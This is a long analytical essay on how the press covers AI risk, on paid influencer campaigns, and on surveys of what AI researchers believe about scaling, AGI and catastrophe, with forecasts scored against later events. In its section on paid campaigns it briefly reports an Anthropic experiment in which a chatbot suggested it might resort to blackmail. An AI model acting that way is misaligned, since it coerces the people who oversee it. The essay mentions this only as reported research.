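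Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2025 or 2026, or for podcasts. Podcasts would need a different method, because a guest may talk for an hour while an expert quoted in a newspaper gets a sentence or two.

### Does the press favour doom?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, thinks the press has given far too much space to people who expect a catastrophe. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites a *Time* cover from June 2023 that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a British analysis of headlines from early that year in which only 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI. She blames the news business, since frightening stories attract readers. A *Guardian* journalist said his paper's article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as its article on the best ones.

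She also complains that reporters rarely explain who is behind the warnings. Besides effective altruism, she points to the rationalist movement, an overlapping community that formed around internet forums. Freethink lists the two movements' largest funders as the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She wants journalists to say who is giving a warning and who pays for their work. Readers would also benefit from knowing whether an optimist owns shares in an AI company or a sceptic is raising money for an alternative.

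Most counts of articles don't support the claim that doom dominates coverage. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found coverage mostly positive and focused on economics, though he concedes that British headlines after ChatGPT were closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes. He is not neutral, because he co-wrote two of the studies that found the press too close to industry.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide a more direct test in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify the harms described in each and sort them into seven categories. In the United States, 37 per cent of articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, such as inequality, and 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse. Only 20 per cent covered the category that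 includes extinction, and the share about extinction itself must have been lower, because that category also includes ordinary failures such as chatbots with weak safeguards.

Allaham and colleagues found that, within this category, left-leaning American outlets concentrated on systems that didn't work properly, while right-leaning ones concentrated on systems that might "annihilate" humankind or escape control. But the right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6 per cent of the American articles. The study also left out most paywalled articles, so its results may not apply to newspapers such as the *Financial Times*.

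A study of tone gives Weiss-Blatt somewhat more support. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the morals of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and exploitation, and less often about progress or cooperation. An estimated 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with between 13 and 15 per cent in the other regions. But North American coverage of other subjects was even more negative, at 41 per cent.

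North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the negative tone of each article, the gap fell to 5 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because warning about AI usually makes an article's tone negative. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and it suggests that North American journalists were, if anything, a little kinder to AI than to those subjects. Neither study identifies who gave the warnings, so a cautionary article could quote Bender on exploited workers or Hinton on extinction.

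Weiss-Blatt and her critics may also be measuring different things. She points to what people read, while most studies count what newspapers print. If one article in ten predicts catastrophe and each of these has five times as many readers as an ordinary article, they get 36 per cent of the reading. The factor of five comes from a single pair of articles, so the true figure could be quite different. But a newspaper that prints mostly cheerful business news can still give its readers a frightening impression of AI.

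The article counts also stop in 2024, and the mood has changed at least twice since then. Weiss-Blatt, writing in 2025 or later, said that talk of AI had moved from threat towards opportunity. According to Johnston, the media ran weeks of serious coverage of the dangers after Coxon resigned in September 2026.

### Casey Newton and the sceptics

Sceptics think the press is biased against them, and one of their main examples is *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay from December 2024. Casey Newton, who co-hosts the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, wrote it for his newsletter, Platformer, after attending an AI conference in Berkeley. He divided opinion into two camps, one that thought AI was "fake and sucks" and one that thought it was "real and dangerous", and sided with the second.

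Birchtree's *AI, self-driving, and evolving your opinions on new tech over time* quotes an argument that the best way to show that AI is real is to describe how people already use it at work and in laboratories. This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI is useless, but it doesn't answer someone who uses language models every day and doubts that they will become AGI.

Newton's main example of a sceptic was Gary Marcus. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, Newton granted that Marcus did not exactly think AI was fake, but said his arguments were "extremely useful" to people who did, because they gave the belief academic credentials. Newton added that this had made Marcus worth reading.

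In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that Newton had emailed him for comment, received notes and published two hours later. He called some of the essay "dead-on" but thought most of it was badly considered. Marcus objected that Newton had left out his books and Senate testimony and had not engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models. He also pointed out that the heads of Microsoft and Google had recently reached similar conclusions. He said he wrote what he believed "often at great personal cost".

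Other critics attacked the division into two camps. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, proposed at least nine kinds of sceptic. He listed Willison among the "technical" ones, who enjoy finding the models' flaws and want to understand what they can do, and Willison (2024) thought that sounded right. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, which fits neither camp. Marcus doesn't fit the first camp either, because he believes that people will eventually build superintelligence. Disconnect, which defended him against Newton, disagreed with him about that.

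Disconnect also pointed to Newton's coverage of cryptocurrency. Earlier in 2024, he had said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about it, because much of what he wrote had been irrelevant or had covered things on which people lost a lot of money. Disconnect described this as typical of technology journalists, who had also adopted companies' own phrases, such as "sharing economy", when writing about firms like Uber. But a journalist who was too generous to one technology isn't necessarily wrong about the next, and many people who were right to doubt cryptocurrency had no special knowledge of language models.

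The essay shows that a prominent journalist can describe sceptics unfairly, but it is weak evidence that the press shuts them out. Newton asked Marcus for his views and told readers that he was worth reading. Fortune's author page, *Gary Marcus*, includes a February 2025 essay on the failure of pure scaling to produce AGI, and two more pieces from April and May 2026. Few academics of any opinion get that much space, so his case is a poor guide to how the press treats lesser-known sceptics.

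### Paid campaigns in 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that by 2026 several organisations worried about extinction were no longer waiting for press coverage and had begun to pay people who make online videos. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, a popular science programme, got 1.8 million.

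The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, had funded 30 video projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A third scheme, the Frame Fellowship, supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their output to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who runs *SciShow*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us was "silly". But creators competing for viewers have an incentive to present the most alarming version of a result. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's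 paper, the video reached 10 million views.

The newspaper reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, but it cites no survey. Readers can't tell whether this describes the field or only the experts the reporters happened to call.

Opponents of regulation have much more money for politics. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors included Anthropic as well as OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so they did not all want the same thing. The money was for electing candidates, and most of it probably did not affect which researchers the public heard.

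The Inquirer reports that political committees with backing from Meta and OpenAI called people who warn about AI "doomers" and accused them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts belonged to industry-backed political groups, investors or the White House, and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

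Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so we can't tell from his figures what share of the criticism came from industry. He also found critics who posted often and had no known ties to industry, including a few on the left who think companies use fear as advertising. A sudden increase in criticism doesn't require coordination, because a post as widely read as Coxon's would have provoked many people to reply at once.

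Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, provides better evidence of payment. Philip Dowdell traced links that passed through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for the clicks they generate. He concluded that the firm had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of their posts did not mention payment. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and only three took a cautious or pro-safety position. Urban Legend declined to comment.

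However, most of these campaigns had little to do with AGI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Model Republic, which also published Johnston's analysis, is not neutral, because it has ties to the Midas Project, which campaigns against misconduct by AI companies. Its evidence about the links is still useful, since other people can follow the same links to check it.

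Critics who reject both the hype and the talk of extinction face hostility as well. Monroe (2026) writes in *The AGI Inquisition* that Bender, Timnit Gebru and the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij were facing a growing number of online attacks on their work and characters, many of them misogynistic. He links the increase to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia said had brought AGI. Monroe is sure that companies organised some of the attacks, but he offers no evidence and no count. Even if nobody organised it, the abuse could lead younger researchers who see it to keep their doubts to themselves.

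Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to both camps had polarised the field. As a result, she said, policymakers now either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights got less attention than they needed.

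## What researchers believe and what they think others believe

Judging whether a newspaper quotes too few sceptics requires knowing how many there are. Surveys give a rough estimate, though the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In a 2022 survey, researchers also guessed their colleagues' opinions.

### The survey that asked researchers about one another

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing, carried out in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. The target group was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in the target group, about 5 per cent of its members.

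Respondents read 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, though they could decline to take a side. In a meta-question about each statement, they then guessed what percentage of the target group would agree with it, in bands of 20 percentage points.

Researchers misjudged each other's views most on scaling. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing methods, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, researchers guessed that 47 per cent would agree.

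| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | 4.33 |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | 2.66 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% | 1.04 |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
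| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | 0.92 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | 0.54 |
| The field should use more insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% | 0.25 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 0.25 |

The last column shows the k that would produce each average guess if researchers guessed purely from the voices they heard, which we get by solving the heard share formula for k. For scaling, k is 47/53 divided by 17/83, so researchers would have to hear from each believer in scaling about 4.3 times as often as from each non-believer.

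This reading fits Marcus's complaint that the field was unreceptive to doubts about scaling in 2022. Michael and colleagues also suspected that popular discussion of the latest large models did not reflect what most NLP researchers thought. But researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe were almost exactly right, so whatever led them to misjudge opinion on scaling did not noticeably affect their guesses about AGI.

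### Other ways to get the same gap

Respondents' guesses leaned towards 50 per cent on many subjects. They underestimated support for the complaint about benchmarks, which was very popular, and overestimated support for the unpopular claim about ethics. Treating every gap between guessed and actual support as a sign of unequal attention leads to odd conclusions. For example, 89 per cent thought NLP research had been good for the world, and the average guess was 73 per cent. By the formula, the field would hear from each member of this majority only a third as often as from each colleague who disagreed.

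A straight line fitted to the other 31 statements shows how strong this tendency was:

average guess ≈ 21 + 0.5 × actual percentage

Researchers would therefore guess that a typical view with 17 per cent support had about 30 per cent. That accounts for 13 of the 30 points between their guess of 47 per cent for scaling and the actual 17 per cent. The other 17 points are still the largest departure from the line for any statement, so researchers probably did misjudge scaling more than most subjects. Comparing 47 per cent with 30 instead of 17 reduces k to about 2.

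Even this correction depends on why respondents lean towards the middle. Cautious respondents may have thought 51 per cent of their colleagues believed in scaling and lowered their answer to 47, which would make k about 5. But if many respondents had no idea and picked the middle band, k could be close to 1. The bands can't explain the gap, because a correct guess about scaling would have counted as 10 per cent, the midpoint of the lowest band.

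The results also depend on who answered. Academics made up 73 per cent of the respondents, and 22 per cent worked in industry. Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents may have expected more of the other respondents to work in industry, and guessed their views accordingly. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of the field's main professional society, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8 per cent of respondents but 26 per cent of the society. More than three quarters of the respondents followed NLP on Twitter.

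By the same arithmetic, nonresponse bias could also explain the gap. Suppose the guesses were right and 47 per cent of the whole field believed in scaling. The survey would still have found 17 per cent if believers were 4.3 times less likely than others to take part. An attention factor of 2.1 combined with a response factor of 2.1 would produce the same gap.

The sweeping phrase "practically any important problem" may have contributed too. Respondents could have guessed how many colleagues were enthusiastic about scaling without noticing how strong the claim was. More than half of respondents thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, so many who rejected the statement were evidently impressed by what scaling had achieved.

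Mistakes of this kind can affect what people work on, whatever causes them. In 2022, someone who wanted to bring linguistics into NLP would have expected about half of her colleagues to sympathise, but four fifths of those surveyed did. If she wanted to work on what her colleagues valued, she might have dropped the idea because she underestimated their support. She might also have wasted effort defending a position that most of them already accepted.

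### The 76 per cent

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI ran alongside its expert panel's March 2025 report. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

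TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* presents this as the opinion of 76 per cent of 475 researchers. The percentage is probably based on fewer people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 per cent is a proportion of about 150 to 260 people.

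A random sample of even 150 people would be enough to show a clear majority, but these respondents may not be representative, because people are more likely to answer questions on a theme they feel strongly about. They may also have leaned towards older methods. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, a view much closer to the hybrid systems Marcus favours than to what the leading AI companies were building.

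The 76 per cent figure also doesn't measure when respondents expect AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI within five years. Respondents who doubted scaling were not necessarily relaxed about AGI either. The Decoder reports that 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 58 per cent doubted scaling and wanted public control. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights another question, in which 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

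The survey also covered the complaint about hype. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the AAAI report that the roboticist Rodney Brooks led, gives the results. About 170 people, or 36 per cent of respondents, chose to answer. Of these, 79 per cent disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality, and 74 per cent said that hype drives the directions of research.

The chapter takes the first figure as a sign that people overrate AI, but someone who thought the public underrated it would have given the same answer. The second figure comes from a question about how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that there was a mismatch and that it did harm. Most of the survey's respondents also skipped the section, and the chapter warns about this self-selection. Those who answered and saw a mismatch make up 28 per cent of the whole sample, so the true share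 could be anywhere from 28 to 92 per cent, depending on what the others thought.

Brooks's chapter describes experienced researchers trying to remain "honest brokers" while newcomers make exaggerated claims. Brooks then asks, "If we are currently left out of the conversations how can we change that?" The "if" is needed because the survey did not ask respondents whether they had been left out. It did ask about remedies, and 87 per cent wanted an effort to teach the public, the press and investors about the variety of AI techniques. That suggests many of them thought outsiders heard too much about one technique, though researchers in any neglected speciality might say the same.

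### Thousands of authors and a seventy-year gap

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues received responses from 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The response rates were 17 and 15 per cent, which is normal for a large survey of experts.

In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart, but the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

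A smaller change of wording also mattered. When respondents gave the year by which machines had a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they gave probabilities for fixed years instead, the 50 per cent date was 34 years away. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore quote dates as far apart as 2116 and 2047 from the same survey, and both be accurate. Such selective quotation could give an audience a badly skewed impression of the field even if no researcher were sidelined.

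Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task became 13 years earlier. Researchers from the conferences added in 2023 had much the same opinions as those from the conferences in both surveys, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and forecasters who have all just seen the same product may well make correlated errors.

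Grace and colleagues tried to reduce nonresponse bias by paying people to take part and saying little about the survey's contents in the invitation, so that strong opinions about the future of AI would give people less reason to reply. They found no bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so campaigners on the subject did not dominate the sample. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, up from 73 per cent in 2022.

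These checks would catch a large bias more easily than a moderate one. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If 20 per cent of researchers with that view replied, and 13 per cent of the others, the overall response rate would still be about 15 per cent. But a result of 38 per cent would then mean that only 29 per cent of the field held the view, which is still a large minority.

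The bias can be much stronger when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the topic. Before it began, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50 per cent. The question was adapted from the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, since the wording differed slightly and the Harvard survey took place more than two years later.

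In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Surveys that reach few researchers in Asia, like the one on NLP, may therefore overstate scepticism among researchers worldwide. Respondents who had thought more about AI's risks also gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. They may have learned something that others hadn't, or they may have studied the risks because they were already worried.

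Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risk, funded the surveys. A critic could reasonably ask whether this influenced the questions. Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review, however, found lower but not negligible estimates. In one from 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38 per cent.

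### A panel that forecasts its own opinions

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has regularly surveyed the same group of people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The rest were 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so LEAP's results reflect the views of a broader group than AI researchers.

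Panelists put more effort into their answers than most survey respondents do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They still disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

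In the panel's AGI forecast, reported in June 2026, most experts expected AGI before 2100, and the median date was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, says the definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of human experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person.

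This date is partly a forecast of other people's opinions, because the institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most of the panel will deny it until 2045, should answer 2045. The wording lets the institute settle the question without an agreed test for AGI, but it can also make the forecast later than the panelists' own timelines.

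An earlier LEAP result shows how easily people confuse what experts believe with what they think other experts believe. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each was closest to reality. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised how the institute had posed and reported the question. The institute then corrected its report. The new wording, in *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

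Two experts can give the same answer but expect different things. One may be certain that 23 in every 100 panelists will choose "rapid" and that the rest will choose something slower. The other may think there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, in which case the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can also show whether opinions really change, because newcomers can't affect the results. Among experts who answered both the first and the eighth surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 per cent. But most participants' views seem to have been fairly stable, since 74 per cent had moved by no more than one point on the institute's scale of AI's impact.

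### Are sceptics a minority?

The typical researcher in these surveys is more sceptical about AGI than the leaders of the top AI companies. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, and the median dates of 2047 and 2050 are decades later than the dates that company leaders talk about, which are only a few years away. LeCun's and Marcus's views on both questions seem to be more common among researchers than among the industry's most prominent people.

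Company staff are under-represented in the surveys, but this probably doesn't explain why most respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. In the AAAI survey, 76 per cent of respondents doubted it, and corporate researchers were 19 per cent of the sample. If only 20 per cent of the corporate researchers had doubts, about 89 per cent of the others must have had them. At those rates, 55 per cent of the field would still be doubtful if company staff made up half of it. This assumes that the people who answered were typical of their colleagues. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

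There is also little evidence that academics and company researchers differ as much as this example supposes. In the NLP survey, people in industry were less likely to think private firms had too much influence, and this was the strongest correlation between respondents' backgrounds and their answers, at only −0.25. None of the ten strongest correlations was between respondents' employers and their views on scaling or AGI, so any such correlation was no larger than 0.19. But only about 70 of the respondents worked in industry, and the views of NLP researchers at a bank, for example, tell us little about opinion at OpenAI.

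The best recent evidence about staff at the leading companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees on pacing AI development. It says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The 1,171 signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. But the letter describes the companies' belief, which signatories didn't have to share. The number of signatures is also only a minimum for how many employees supported the request, because we can't tell whether the others disagreed, were afraid to sign or never read the letter.

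In both AI Impacts surveys, most researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, so LeCun's complete lack of concern is a minority view. But Christiano's "coin flip" is also far above the median. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is less unusual than it may sound to readers, since a large minority of researchers give similar numbers, although his covers a single decade and the surveys set no such deadline.

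These results give a field share, but they can't show whether sceptics get less than their share of attention, because the studies of news sources didn't record experts' views on AGI. If 76 per cent of researchers doubt scaling and an editor gives both sides equal time to be fair, k for the doubters is about 0.3, which means each believer in scaling gets roughly three times as much attention as each doubter.

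Researchers' opinions about slowing AI development may be changing. In the AAAI survey, 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The two results are compatible, since a researcher could want OpenAI to slow down without wanting to halt her own work on medical images. But if the newer figure is typical of the field, researchers who call for a slowdown are no longer dissenters within it, though they may still be at some of the companies that employ them.

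## How the forecasts turned out

Some AI researchers' forecasts can now be checked against events. If sidelining sceptics biased the field's forecasts, they should have been too early, and if sidelining researchers who expected faster progress biased them, they should have been too late. The direction of an error doesn't reveal its cause, because researchers can misjudge a technology without ignoring anybody. But it can rule out some causes, since a shortage of sceptics can't explain why a field expected something decades later than it happened.

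### The founders' optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected the field to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

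Both men were leaders of AI when their colleagues were avoiding lunch with Dreyfus, so their errors fit the idea that the field listened to too few sceptics. Another, simpler explanation is that early programs had made quick progress on small problems, and few people yet understood how badly the combinatorial explosion would limit them on large ones.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and to earlier predictions whose dates had already passed. Comparing experts with non-experts can hide differences within each group, such as the two-decade gap that AI Impacts later found between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Still, if people predict that human-level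 AI is about twenty years away no matter when they make the prediction, evidence about AI probably has little influence on the date they choose.

Larger surveys gave more distant dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that the date among machine learning researchers was 2058 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2019 one. It was still 2060 in 2022, then moved to 2047 in 2023. Müller and Bostrom had included people at a conference on AGI, so the later date in the 2016 survey may reflect a different sample rather than a change of mind.

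A group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076, shortly before large language models took off. A change of sample can't explain this 14-year shift. Nobody can yet say which forecast is closest, but the shift to earlier dates in 2023 suggests that many researchers had come to think the previous forecasts were too late.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

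Shorter-range forecasts are easier to score. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
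| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each question, the specialists gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the four results together about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts, but only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one test of the forecasters than to four.

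The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

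Superforecasters made the largest errors, though most work outside AI and don't rely on AI companies to pay them or AI conferences to review their papers. A habit of assuming that dramatic change is unlikely, which usually makes forecasts more accurate, would explain these errors even if no one in the field were sidelined.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the following years and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, but he also marks down his own forecasts.

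In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. His forecast was bolder than most, but the best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

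Todd blames part of his error on how he read the scores. He had treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as tiny, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20. One way to correct for this is to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), rather than p itself. The FrontierMath record was 2 per cent in late 2024. By the end of 2025 the odds had grown about 34-fold, and the same growth again would give 96 per cent a year later, close to what happened. But even with the right method, the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, scored 24 per cent, and starting from that figure gives a forecast of only 60 per cent.

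The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, an OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

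Forecasts were still lagging behind AI progress in spring 2026. Between April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3 hours 24 minutes. Before the survey closed, METR, an independent evaluator that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

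These errors count strongly against the claim that a shortage of sceptics had led the field to predict advances in AI's abilities too early. They fit the opposite claim, that people with bolder forecasts got too little attention, but don't prove it. Todd attributes the errors to progress speeding up after 2024 and to many people, including him, being unsure the faster trend would last.

### The enthusiasts' misses

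Company leaders mostly erred the other way. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and eighteen months would have done pretty well. The error is small in months, but a firm that planned its staffing around a six-month prediction would have been badly unprepared if it took eighteen.

Some famous predictions fared worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, of which only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. It marks four as missed: Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei's, made in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Amodei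 later said that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate can't be taken as the rate for enthusiasts in general.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, something they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. But they underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Their scenario had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

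Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They argued that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. Much of this revision depends on a rough estimate, because METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold.

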